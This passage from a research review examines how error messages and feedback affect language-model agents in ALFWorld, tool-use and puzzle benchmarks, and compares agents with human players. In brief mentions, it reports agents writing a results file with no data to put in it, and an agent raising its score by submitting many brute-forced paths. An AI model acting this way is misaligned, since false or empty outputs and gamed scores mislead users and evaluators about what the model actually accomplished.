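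Feedback also depends on the validator detecting the error. The TextWorld study included a small programming test in which the validator showed the model the result of one public test and kept the other tests hidden. On all 15 tasks, Qwen's first answer passed the public test, so the validator had no error to report. One of those answers failed a hidden test, and none of the four kinds of feedback could have corrected it.

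### Which contents have measured support

The strongest evidence is for error messages that name an action the agent can take immediately. They helped both small open models in TextWorld and recent OpenAI models facing rate limits and missing permissions, despite very different tasks and faults. They also make a test easiest, because the agent can follow them without working out what went wrong. Designers who want agents to complete their tasks should probably name the action, but researchers measuring whether agents can infer the rules have good reason to leave it out.

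The evidence for stating the cause of an error is more mixed. Stating it helped when a login had expired and the agent could renew it, but lowered recovery when the cause gave the agent a reason to stop. The VirtualHome comparisons are the closest to ALFWorld's problem because they add the unmet precondition to an otherwise similar message. The gain was about 11 points in one set of simulated tasks and less than half a point in the next, with models that are now several generations old. There is good evidence that reliable information about the result of an action helps when the agent would otherwise have to guess, although a cautious model may gain little from it.

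There is little evidence that repeating the agent's own mistake back to it raises success, or that a JSON record does better than a sentence with the same facts. Woo and colleagues also describe earlier work on agents that write database queries, in which raw database errors did about as well as feedback based on the database's structure. Success seems to depend on whether the message adds information that the agent lacks and can act on. In ALFWorld, the missing information is often a hidden rule. No experiment here isolates the effect of stating such a rule to a current model without also giving it a list of valid commands or a recommended next step.

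## Tests of whether agents use the feedback they receive

Clearer feedback can improve a score only if the agent acts on it. Researchers can test this by changing the feedback so that the right next action also changes, then checking whether the agent switches to that action. Some trained agents continue with their plan after reading that an action failed, and some very small models become more likely to repeat a command after the transcript shows that it failed.

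### How little an agent needs to observe

Chen and Chen designed LOOKOUT, a set of these tests for ALFWorld. They first used Patrol, the simple script mentioned earlier, to find out how much an agent has to observe to finish the games. Patrol ranks the types of receptacle by how often they held the target object in the training games. It visits them in that order, opens any that are closed, and at each stop checks only whether the target is there.

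In one game, the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Patrol visits cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds a bowl in the last of these, then takes, cleans and places it, finishing in ten steps. Patrol solves all 134 unseen games and 138 of the 140 validation games set in familiar rooms. ALFWorld's own hand-written expert program, which can read the game's hidden state, solves 90.3% and 83.6% of these sets, respectively.

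Patrol's programmers built in the rules of the game, so it doesn't have to learn them. Its success fits the theory that an agent needs little information from failure messages if it already has the rules. Its success also means that a high score is weak evidence that an agent checks the results of its actions.

An agent may not need the observation to learn whether the target is in a receptacle. Many trained agents receive a list of admissible actions at every step, and `take bowl 1 from cabinet 4` appears on the list only if the bowl is visible in that cabinet. A version of Patrol that reads only this list also solves every unseen game. Chen and Chen then added false entries so that the list included taking the target from every receptacle. The list-reading version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that reads observations still solved every game.

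### What trained agents respond to

To find out which input an agent relies on, Chen and Chen measured its *responsiveness* to small edits. Let x be everything the agent reads at one step, which is the task, its last two actions and observations, the current observation and the list of actions. Let xᵉ be the same input after an edit e, and let A_e be an action that the edit should make more or less likely. If π(A | x) is the probability that the agent chooses action A after reading x, then

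R_e = σ_e [π(A_e | xᵉ) − π(A_e | x)],

where σ_e is +1 if the edit should make the action more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and an agent that ignores it scores 0. For example, suppose the agent is standing at an empty cabinet and the edit adds the target to the description. If the probability of taking the target rises from 0 to 0.5, the responsiveness is 0.5.

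The researchers used four kinds of edit: adding the target, removing it, showing a closed receptacle as open and empty, and reporting a successful action as "Nothing happens." They applied each to the observation, to the list, or to both. This produced 6,494 inputs from 1,376 moments in solved games, and each agent answered every input eight times.

They also ran complete games with empty observations, false entries in the list, or both. The table shows success on the unseen games, and its last column gives the responsiveness when both the observation and the list indicated that a successful action had failed. PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are reinforcement learning methods.

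| Agent | Normal | Observations emptied | False entries in the list | Both | Responsiveness to "Nothing happens." |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PPO | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 0.03 |

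The trained 7B agent solved 91.8% of the games normally and still solved 74.6% when it could read no observations. Its success collapsed only when the list was unreliable too. The agent uses information about the room, but it can get most of what it needs from either the observations or the list. Averaged over the four kinds of edit, it responded more to changes in the observation (0.50) than to changes in the list (0.25). The 1.5B agent, trained with the same method, responded more to changes in the list (0.44) than to changes in the observation (0.24). Rewriting the observations would therefore probably influence the 7B agent more than the 1.5B agent, which could not be predicted from their normal scores.

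When Chen and Chen removed the list, every one of these agents failed every game. The list had supplied the exact names as well as the state of the room. Without it, the 7B agent entered `go to coffee table 1` for a receptacle that is named `coffeetable 1` in the game.

### When "Nothing happens." means try again

Four of the five agents in the table barely reacted when "Nothing happens" replaced a success message. They may still have read the message, because in the ordinary game a command that gets this reply will fail again, so an agent has good reason not to repeat it.

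In the silent-failure test, which uses the altered game described earlier, valid manipulations sometimes fail at random, so the right response to the same two words is instead to retry. An agent with a list of admissible actions can tell a random failure from an invalid command, because a command still on the list is valid and worth retrying.

The trained 7B agent repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases but still solved 87.3% of the games. Without an instruction to retry, Patrol solved about a third of them. The trained agent carried on as if the action had worked, then noticed the problem when the next step it wanted was missing from the list, so it recovered using feedback from the list rather than the message. This delay added an average of 7.4 steps per game.

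Chen and Chen conclude that these agents barely track the outcomes of their actions. The low number of retries is weak evidence for this, because an agent could have read the message but learned in training not to repeat actions. The edited inputs are stronger evidence. If an agent carries on with its plan after being told that it failed to pick up a bowl, it will walk to the sink without the bowl, which makes no sense in either version of the game.

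The agents may have lacked practice, since an agent that chooses from a list of valid commands rarely sees "Nothing happens." in training and has little chance to learn how to respond. Chen and Chen suggest training a comparison agent on games with random failures, which would distinguish an inability to use the message from a lack of exposure to it. The GRPO agent's responsiveness of 0.30 shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce agents that ignore the message.

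The trained 7B agent does act on other text. When the researchers added a hint that correctly named a receptacle holding the target, the agent solved 99.3% of the games. When the hint was false, the agent went to the named receptacle first in every unseen game, and its success rate fell to 64.9%.

An agent that ignores "Nothing happens." may therefore still respond to a message that gives it something specific to do. The untrained 7B model in the table had a responsiveness of only 0.01 to that two-word reply, yet ALIGN helped the same model a great deal. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different instructions. LOOKOUT weakens the case for rewriting feedback, but mainly for trained agents that receive a list of actions. This is consistent with ALIGN's gain of only four games for a trained agent in its usual set-up.

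### Why recording a failure can lead to a repeat

Most agent software adds each failed command and its error message to the transcript, on the assumption that the model will avoid the command next time. But language models also tend to copy text already in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured whether models are more likely to avoid the failed command or repeat it.

Let C be the transcript before an attempt, a the command that will fail, and o the error message. The *corrective gain* compares the log-probability of writing the command before and after the software records the failure:

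G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

A positive gain means the record made the model less likely to repeat the command, as intended, and a negative gain means it made a repeat more likely.

Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each failed call was a correct call with a typical mistake added, such as a missing argument or a slightly wrong tool name. The gain was negative for all six models, meaning that the failed call became more likely after the attempt. The gain averaged −17.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) for a whole call, or −1.03 per token (word fragment), which multiplies the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after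 it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." Any increase that remains must come from the presence of the call, which gives a copying effect. The further change when the real error message returns is the effect of its meaning:

−G = Δ_copy + Δ_meaning

Copying contributed an average of 14.5 nats and meaning 2.8, so the text of the failed call accounted for about 83% of the effect. The meaning term had the wrong sign, since the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps by naming the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tests, where the three smallest models repaired short Python programs, the error messages discouraged a repeat a little, but copying was typically about 61 times as strong.

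The rise from 0.06 to 0.54 probably overstates the effect in a real agent loop. Gumaan supplied the mistakes, and most were calls the models would not have written, so their probability had a lot of room to rise. When an agent makes its own mistake, the command is already likely before the first attempt, so its probability has less room to rise.

The average also covers large differences between models. If each model had written its most probable next call after the failure, the three SmolLM2 models would have repeated the failed call exactly in 27% to 43% of cases. Qwen2.5-0.5B would have done so in 3% of cases, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B in none.

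The most direct challenge to rewriting error messages comes from a test in which Gumaan changed only the message shown to two models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Shortening it to a bare error category had almost no effect on the probability that the models would repeat the failed call. The same was true of expanding it to include the tool's correct format and a hint naming the right argument. Both changes were under 0.3 nats, with intervals that included zero.

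This contradicts the idea that a better explanation will stop a model from repeating itself, at least for models of this size. The explanation may still have been useful, because the test measured only the failed call. The hint could also have made the correct call more likely.

### Repairs that reduce repetition

If the text of the failed call causes the trouble, removing or blocking that text should help. Gumaan tried several ways of doing this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks, allowing up to six steps per task. The model always chose its most probable next token.

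| What the software does after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps both, but blocks the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
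| Uses the description and the block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failure from the transcript was by far the worst option. It restored the exact transcript that had led to the mistake, so a model that always picks its most probable token makes the same mistake again. Models that choose with some randomness would repeat it less often. Gumaan concludes that the transcript after a failure must differ from the one before it, but should not include the failed call.

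The short description met this condition. It removed about 76% of the increase in the probability of a repeat. A version that noted only that attempt 1 had failed, without a diagnosis, did at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call rather than explaining the error.

The agent did not solve more tasks with any of the repairs that removed or blocked the failed call. In one run with the block, it kept making the faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument, so the calls were no longer identical but the agent was no closer to a solution. In 18% of its actions across all runs, the model wrote prose where it should have called a tool, and no change to the transcript can fix that. The instruction not to repeat failed calls had the opposite pattern. The agent solved four more tasks with it, but the effect on repetition could not be distinguished from chance.

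Deletion had a different effect on a larger model. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused Qwen3-8B's ALFWorld games a quarter or half of the way through. They then changed only the history the agent could read, leaving the state of the room and the number of remaining steps unchanged.

Inserting one failed command and its reply lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 points, compared with 0.9 to 2.3 points for neutral text of the same length. With up to three insertions, the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. Deleting one existing failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, but the researchers measured this on a different set of games.

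Deletion may have helped here because the agents had often done other things since the failure, so removing it did not return them to the same point. Model size may also matter, since Qwen3-8B is more than ten times the size of Gumaan's model. Either way, leaving a failure in the history did only a few points of damage, while ALIGN's rewritten messages added 39 points for a model of similar size. Copying therefore reduces the benefit of a clear message in ALFWorld but does not cancel it.

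### Tests on larger models

The copying effect became weaker as models got larger within each family that Gumaan tested. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan gives it mainly to warn against using it.

Woo and colleagues later computed the corrective gain for most of their open models, which have between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The average was +0.45 nats per token for the smaller group and +0.52 for the larger one, compared with −1.03 for Gumaan's models. The record of a failure still made a repeat more likely in about 12% of cases.

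Size may not be the only reason for the change of sign. The failed calls in these tests were mostly sensible requests that a model would probably have made anyway, so their probability started high and had more room to fall. A positive gain isn't always good, because most of these models already repeated their calls too rarely after temporary faults.

Models well above the range Gumaan tested can still keep trying something that cannot work. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service they had set to refuse every request. With the ordinary error format, Qwen3-8B sent an average of 7.7 requests per task and Qwen3-32B sent 3.8. The models wrote a results file in five of the 12 runs, although they had no data to put in it. When the software repeated the error in a new user message with advice to stop and tell the user, the models made only one request per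 run and reported the problem in all 12 runs. This small test suggests that both models could use the error information when it was presented this way.

The strongest models of 2026 still sometimes repeat failed actions. *RoboQuest* (2026) includes a box locked by a chain of sliding bolts, some of which block others. When a cover hides the mechanism, the agent has to pull bolts and see what moves. A bolt that doesn't move gives about as much information as "Nothing happens." GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.4% of episodes without the cover and 96.4% with it, but Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94.4% to 36.8% when the cover was added. In 12 of 26 failed attempts, Opus pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

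Agents can also fail to use clear feedback. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted solutions in the environments of existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, agents read that a certain command would return the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer attributes this to a lack of curiosity about unexpected information. Some agents may instead have regarded the command as cheating, which would make the result less relevant to ordinary error messages.

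*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates what agents believe about simple grid worlds and compares this with the moves they make. Some of the agents' failures seem to come from how they turn information into action rather than from missing information, so clearer feedback would do little to prevent them.

### Better scores from worse observations

In one experiment, agents did better when their feedback was often false. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) used a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and some parts block others from moving. The agent chooses a part to move, sees the result, and has 20 attempts to free the target part.

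In the first test, OpenAI's o1 controlled a robot arm to solve a puzzle, using one of three kinds of observation: ordinary camera images, images with added depth information, or an exact written description of every part's position. It solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials with each kind. It reached that 80% success rate in 11 steps with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misjudged the result of an action in about 22% of steps with the images and only 5% with the description. With ten trials of each kind, the difference in speed could be due to chance.

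Zenkri and Brock then tested the idea more directly in a simulation with GPT-4o. The model received written descriptions, and the software reversed the reported result of its action with a set probability, without changing the puzzle. With accurate reports, GPT-4o succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that, or roughly 20 of 30, when 40% of the reports were false, and fell with more errors. Reports that are wrong half the time carry no information about whether an action worked, so at 40% the model could learn very little from them.

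The likely explanation is that false reports broke loops. The researchers counted a loop whenever the same series of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. Loops were most common with accurate reports, at about 80%, and were about 26% less frequent when 40% of the reports were false. Trials with fewer loops also succeeded more often. If a part doesn't move, an accurate report describes the same situation as before, and the model tends to choose the same actions again, whereas a false report gives it different input.

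The gain is too large to be due to luck alone, but the best error rate is uncertain because each rate had only 30 trials. The loop explanation is based on a correlation. Both models are now old, and Zenkri and Brock caution that newer ones may behave differently.

In Lockbox, a change that added almost no useful information nearly tripled the success rate. This makes it more plausible that the new sentence in the ALFWorld pilot helped partly by breaking up a repetitive transcript. The result does not contradict the case for rewriting vague messages, because the Lockbox experiment did not replace a vague message with a clear one.

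### When more feedback lowers the score

More detailed feedback can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) added a critic, a second model that monitors an agent and warns it when failure seems likely. The agents answered HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles.

| What the critic sends | Success of Qwen3-8B | Success of MiniMax-M2.1 |
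|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| Standard warning | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| Warning with an explanation | 54.0% | 24.7% |

The explanations were specific to the task and to the action the critic had flagged. They recovered some of the loss for Qwen3-8B but made the loss considerably worse for MiniMax-M2.1. Nearly all the harm came from warnings in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Such a warning often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and search for another. The critic was good at predicting failure, so poor predictions are not the main explanation for the harm.

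Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple formula. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that the feedback rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d.

Without warnings, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the games in a pilot on ALFWorld. The warnings turned about 12% of those failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. The net effect was still a gain of about 4.5 percentage points (0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56), because the agent rarely succeeded without warnings and so had few successes to lose.

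These results contradict the general claim that more informative feedback is better. They are less relevant to rewriting "Nothing happens.", because a critic's warning is a prediction that may interrupt a good plan, while a rewritten error message appears only after a command has failed. ALIGN's messages, for example, turned far more failed games into successes than successes into failures.

The formula suggests more caution with strong agents. If an agent already wins 95% of its games, a new message that turns half of its failures into wins raises its win rate by only 2.5 percentage points. That gain disappears if the message also makes the agent fail in about 2.6% of the games it used to win.

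## Telling a failure to learn the rules from a failure of capability

To tell whether an agent failed because it had not learned the rules or because it lacked the capability, researchers can run it on the same games under four conditions.

| | Original messages | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Rules not stated | S₀ | S_messages |
| Rules stated in the instructions | S_rules | S_both |

Each entry is a success rate, and three useful measures follow from them:

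- The *knowledge gap*, S_rules − S₀, is the rise in the score when the agent gets the rules.
- The *remaining gap*, 100% − S_rules, is the share of games that the agent still loses when it has the rules.
- The *share closed by the rewrite*, (S_messages − S₀) / (S_rules − S₀), compares the gain from clearer messages with the knowledge gap.

Suppose an agent wins 20% of its games with the original messages, 80% with the rules stated, and 65% with rewritten messages. The knowledge gap is 60 points, the remaining gap is 20 points, and the rewrite closes 75% of the knowledge gap. This agent fails mostly because it doesn't learn the rules, and clearer messages would prevent most of those failures.

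The fourth run, with both aids, shows how much their effects overlap. If the new messages help only because the agent learns the rules from them, they should add almost nothing for an agent that already has the rules.

| Result | Most likely meaning | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the rules raises the score a lot | The agent could do the task but lacked the rules | The text also contained a plan for winning |
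| Stating the rules changes little, and the score stays low | The agent lacks the capability | The rules were incomplete, or the agent overlooked them |
| The rewrite closes most of the knowledge gap | The agent can learn the rules from clear messages | Any new text would have broken a loop |
| The rewrite closes little of a large knowledge gap | The agent does not learn from messages, even clear ones | The new messages left out the rules that mattered |
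| The rewrite helps more than stating the rules | The stated rules were incomplete | The agent needs a reminder at the moment of the mistake |

A small knowledge gap can also be misleading. If the score is high, the agent probably knows the rules already or learns them quickly. If the score is low, the agent cannot use the rules, and the test does not show whether it could have learned them. An agent can fail both to learn the rules and to use them.

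### A test with a ready-made manual

Liu and colleagues ran all four conditions on ALFWorld with two small models. They took the ten stated rules from AutoManual, an earlier system in which a GPT-4-based program plays the games and writes a manual for other agents. In these rules, they changed `put` to `move` to match the newer command and replaced a piece of code for finding objects with a description in words. ALIGN's interface supplied the rewritten messages.

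| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 13.4% | 15.7% |
| AutoManual's rules | 29.1% | 52.2% |
| ALIGN's interface | 60.4% | 47.8% |
| Both | 64.9% | 53.7% |
| Knowledge gap | 15.7 points | 36.6 points |
| Remaining gap | 70.9 points | 47.8 points |
| Share of the knowledge gap that ALIGN closed | 300% | 88% |
| Overlap between the two gains | 11.2 points | 30.6 points |

A share of 300% would be impossible if the manual contained every rule that Qwen2.5-7B needed and ALIGN's messages helped only by teaching those rules. The manual mostly gives recipes for each type of task, whereas ALIGN's messages explain why a particular command failed. An agent can know that it should heat the egg and then put it on the table without knowing where it has to stand to do so.

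With the manual alone, Qwen2.5-7B lost 95 of the 134 games, which leaves a gap of 71 points. It would be a mistake to attribute that whole gap to a lack of capability. The model won 48 more games when it also had ALIGN's interface, so a better interface could fix at least that many of the losses.

The benefits of the manual and ALIGN's interface overlap far more for Qwen3-8B. With the manual already in its instructions, the interface added only two wins, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-7B mostly knows what to do but fails to carry it out, while the reverse is true of Qwen3-8B. Another explanation is that Qwen3-8B is better at applying rules it read at the start of the game.

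Both comparisons are flawed because ALIGN's interface also states rules at the start. The run labelled "ALIGN's interface" therefore tests those rules together with the rewritten messages, and some of the overlap for Qwen3-8B may come from two sets of instructions that give similar information. Qwen3-8B was also using an interface built for the older model.

The ALIGN ablation gives a cleaner test for Qwen2.5-7B because it separates the effect of the opening rules from that of the messages. The knowledge gap is 13.4 points, and rewriting the messages alone produced a gain 283% as large as that gap. The result is nearly the same with ALIGN's own rules as with AutoManual's, so the agent's difficulty was not specific to one manual. There is no such ablation for Qwen3-8B.

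With both aids, Qwen2.5-7B still lost 47 games and Qwen3-8B lost 62. Some of these losses probably reflect limited capability, since GPT-4.1 lost only nine games with an ALIGN interface. But confirming this would require a complete set of rules.

### A helper that looks for the rules

In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) left the messages unchanged and added a second model, the helper, to work out the rules. The first model, the actor, plays the game. After every six actions, the helper reads the full history, summarises progress, suggests hidden rules that could explain recent failures, and writes a new plan. The actor reads this analysis before it continues. The helper has instructions to treat confusing feedback as a sign of a hidden rule, not as an error in the environment.

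The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B as the helper in two stages. It first learned to imitate a larger model's analyses. In the second stage, it wrote several analyses of the same partly played game, and an actor continued the game with each one. An analysis earned a reward of 1 if the actor made progress within the next ten actions, and 0 otherwise. The training games came from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

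The table shows ALFWorld results with Qwen2.5-7B as the actor.

| Helper | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 90.3% |

Even without a helper, the actor won five times as many games as the same model did in ALIGN's baseline. The prompt here included worked examples and an instruction to write a short thought before each action, which probably explain most of the difference. The size of a knowledge gap therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

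The actor succeeded in 15 fewer games with the untrained small helper than without it. A wrong theory can be worse than none, as in the hand-towel episode. Chen and colleagues also think that poor analyses interrupt an actor that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Did the trained helper infer the rules or remember them?

ALFWorld's rules are the same in every game, so a helper could learn them in training and repeat them in the test. Chen and colleagues list their method as using no outside knowledge, but they count only knowledge supplied as text, and a model can also store rules in its weights. When they trained the actor itself on the same two environments, it won 94.8% of the ALFWorld games without a helper.

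Results on the three environments that the helper did not train on give a better idea of what it learned. These were BabyAI (moving around a grid and handling objects), Jericho (text adventure games) and a set of planning puzzles. The next table converts the published success rates into numbers of tasks solved.

| Actor and environments | No helper | Untrained 7B helper | Trained 7B helper |
|---|---|---|---|
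| Qwen2.5-7B, the two training environments (224 tasks) | 122 | 121 | 180 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the three new environments (192 tasks) | 53 | 59 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B, the two training environments (224 tasks) | 22 | 22 | 83 |
| Llama 3 8B, the three new environments (192 tasks) | 36 | 35 | 58 |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the actor, training the helper added 59 successes in the familiar environments but only three in the new ones. On BabyAI, the actor solved 56 tasks with the trained helper and 55 with the untrained one. On the planning puzzles, the actor did best without a helper, solving 11 of 60 compared with five. Most of what the helper learned seems to have been specific to ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

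The results with Llama 3 8B are more favourable. The trained helper added 23 successes in the new environments, so some of its training carried over, at least for a weak actor. The gain may have come from better planning, since every analysis includes a new plan as well as any guesses about the rules.

One published analysis looks like inference. In ScienceWorld, the actor repeatedly fails to "go to outside" from a workshop. The trained helper gives two possible explanations, that the wording is wrong or that a door is in the way. It then identifies the only door in the opening description, which leads to a hallway, and tells the actor to try that route. In published examples from two other models, the helper identifies nothing confusing in the feedback and only plans the next step.

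A direct test would be to change ALFWorld's rules after training. For example, the agent could be allowed to carry two objects but required to close each cabinet before walking away. A helper that infers rules would adapt after a few failures, while one that remembers them would keep giving the old advice.

### Worlds that only an informed agent can win

Memory is much less of a problem if the rules are new. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules and names made of random syllables. In one of them, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct settings for the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has first made one further move. If the agent takes too long, everything stops.

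Each world had to pass a test with a reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model had to reach the goal in at least eight of ten attempts with a note of up to 300 characters stating the rules, and in no more than two of ten without the note. In the worlds that passed, it succeeded in 95.8% of attempts with the note and 0.6% without it. Because the test selected worlds where the model rarely fails when given the rules, a failure in these worlds is nearly always a failure to learn them.

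Liu then let six models play each world eight times in a single conversation, keeping the full history. The layout and starting values changed each time but the rules did not, so an agent could not succeed by repeating an earlier route. The table gives average progress on a scale from 0 to 5. The middle column covers the last four attempts, and the last column shows the share of the knowledge gap that the agent closed through its own experience.

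| Model | No information | Own experience | Rules stated | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 26% |

All six models can use the rules, but they differ greatly in how well they discover them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does almost as well as GPT-6 Astra when both are given the rules, but less than half as well when they have to discover them. A benchmark that gave models the rules would show almost none of this difference.

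Liu selected worlds with a large knowledge gap, so the results do not show how common rule-learning failures are in other benchmarks. During selection, several notes failed the test with the reference model until Liu reworded them, even though they already stated every rule. An agent that fails after reading the rules may therefore have been given complete rules in a form it could not use.

Liu also checked directly which rules agents had worked out. In a second set-up, a new agent played each attempt and wrote a 300-character note for the next agent. A separate model compared the notes with a list of facts about the world. After five attempts, the notes from the two strongest models stated about half of the facts correctly. They got only about 5% of the facts wrong, so the main problem was rules that the agents had not found.

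The agent's notes contained more of the rules when it could also read the full record of earlier attempts. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of correct facts rose from 24% to 47% on 12 worlds that included the hardest ones. An agent often needs to compare several failures to see what they have in common. Removing failed commands from its history to stop it from copying them may therefore also remove the evidence for the rule.

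### When stating the rules hardly helps

In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a model that could make little use of the rules even when it had them. In their benchmark's puzzles, the agent draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. If the agent tries to walk through a wall, the board does not change. If it submits an invalid path, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule but does not state the rule.

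The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level the agent solves, the researchers divide the average number of actions people needed by the number the agent needed, then square the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people did gets a quarter of the credit. An unsolved level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

On eight of the games, Ning and colleagues compared three prompts: the usual one, one with the rules added, and one with general advice about as long as the rules. The advice explained the controls and how to test ideas, but stated none of the game's rules. This comparison matters because a longer prompt can help or hurt for reasons unrelated to the rules. The table gives scores out of 100 over the first five levels.

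| Model | Usual prompt | General advice | Rules stated | Runs that solved all five levels, with the usual prompt and with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 5 and 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on 22 other games | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 7 and 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 30 and 40 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 25 and 40 of 40 |

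When given the rules, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved everything, so nearly all the points they had lost came from not knowing the rules. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the rules raised its score only one point more than giving it general advice, so its main problem was a lack of capability.

Reinforcement learning on other puzzles raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by about 8 points without the rules and about 38 points with them. The training seems to have improved the model's ability to act on rules much more than its ability to find them, although four of the eight test games combined rules from the training games in new ways. The untrained model's tiny knowledge gap had hidden a rule-learning problem, which became visible only once the model could use the rules.

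Even the trained model's score of 47.7 is probably too low a measure of what it could do with the rules. It often used its whole output limit thinking about them, and 57% of its responses contained no actions. When that happened, the software made a random move for it.

The efficiency score also makes the knowledge gap look larger than a success rate would. An agent that has to discover a rule must use actions to experiment, and it loses points for them even if it learns as fast as possible. Opus 5 solved all five levels in 75% of its runs with the usual prompt, so its knowledge gap was 25 points by rate of complete success and 38 by efficiency score.

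On the main benchmark, which has 17 private games with 20 levels each, the models are not told the rules. The best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5, solved 24% of the levels. The later levels are larger and require harder planning, so this figure reflects other skills as well as rule learning. The format of the board also affects some models' scores. When the researchers replaced the text version with the raw grid, Opus 5's score barely changed (30.6 to 30.3), while Kimi K3's fell from 24.6 to 8.7. Without that comparison, readers could have mistaken Kimi K3's trouble reading the grid for trouble learning the rules.

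An agent can also win without learning the rules. When Opus 5 could write and run programs, its score on the private games rose to 68.1. Some of these programs generated many paths and submitted them until the game accepted one. Excluding levels where a program tried three or more paths in a single turn lowered the score to 55.3.

### People and agents in unfamiliar games

If people cannot infer a rule from the same feedback either, an agent's failure to infer it is weaker evidence that the agent lacks capability. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) tested both people and agents on 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. One of them is an office game in which hard work earns no promotion but taking a co-worker's lunch does. Players get five attempts at each game, or ten at the hardest ones.

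Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. They were paid, with extra rewards for the highest scores, and could not use AI tools or write code. The table shows a player's best score and average score across all attempts, both averaged over all games. A score of 100 is the best known result. OpenCode and Claude Code are software packages that let a model use files and run programs.

| Player | Best attempt | All attempts |
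|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Average participant | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Ten of the eleven models tested in OpenCode beat the average participant, often by a wide margin. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people outscored every agent, but that human score takes the best of more than 20 players separately for each game, whereas an agent's score is an average over three runs. The games are clearly learnable from their feedback, and the strongest agents now learn them better than a typical student does, although being able to write programs gave the agents an advantage.

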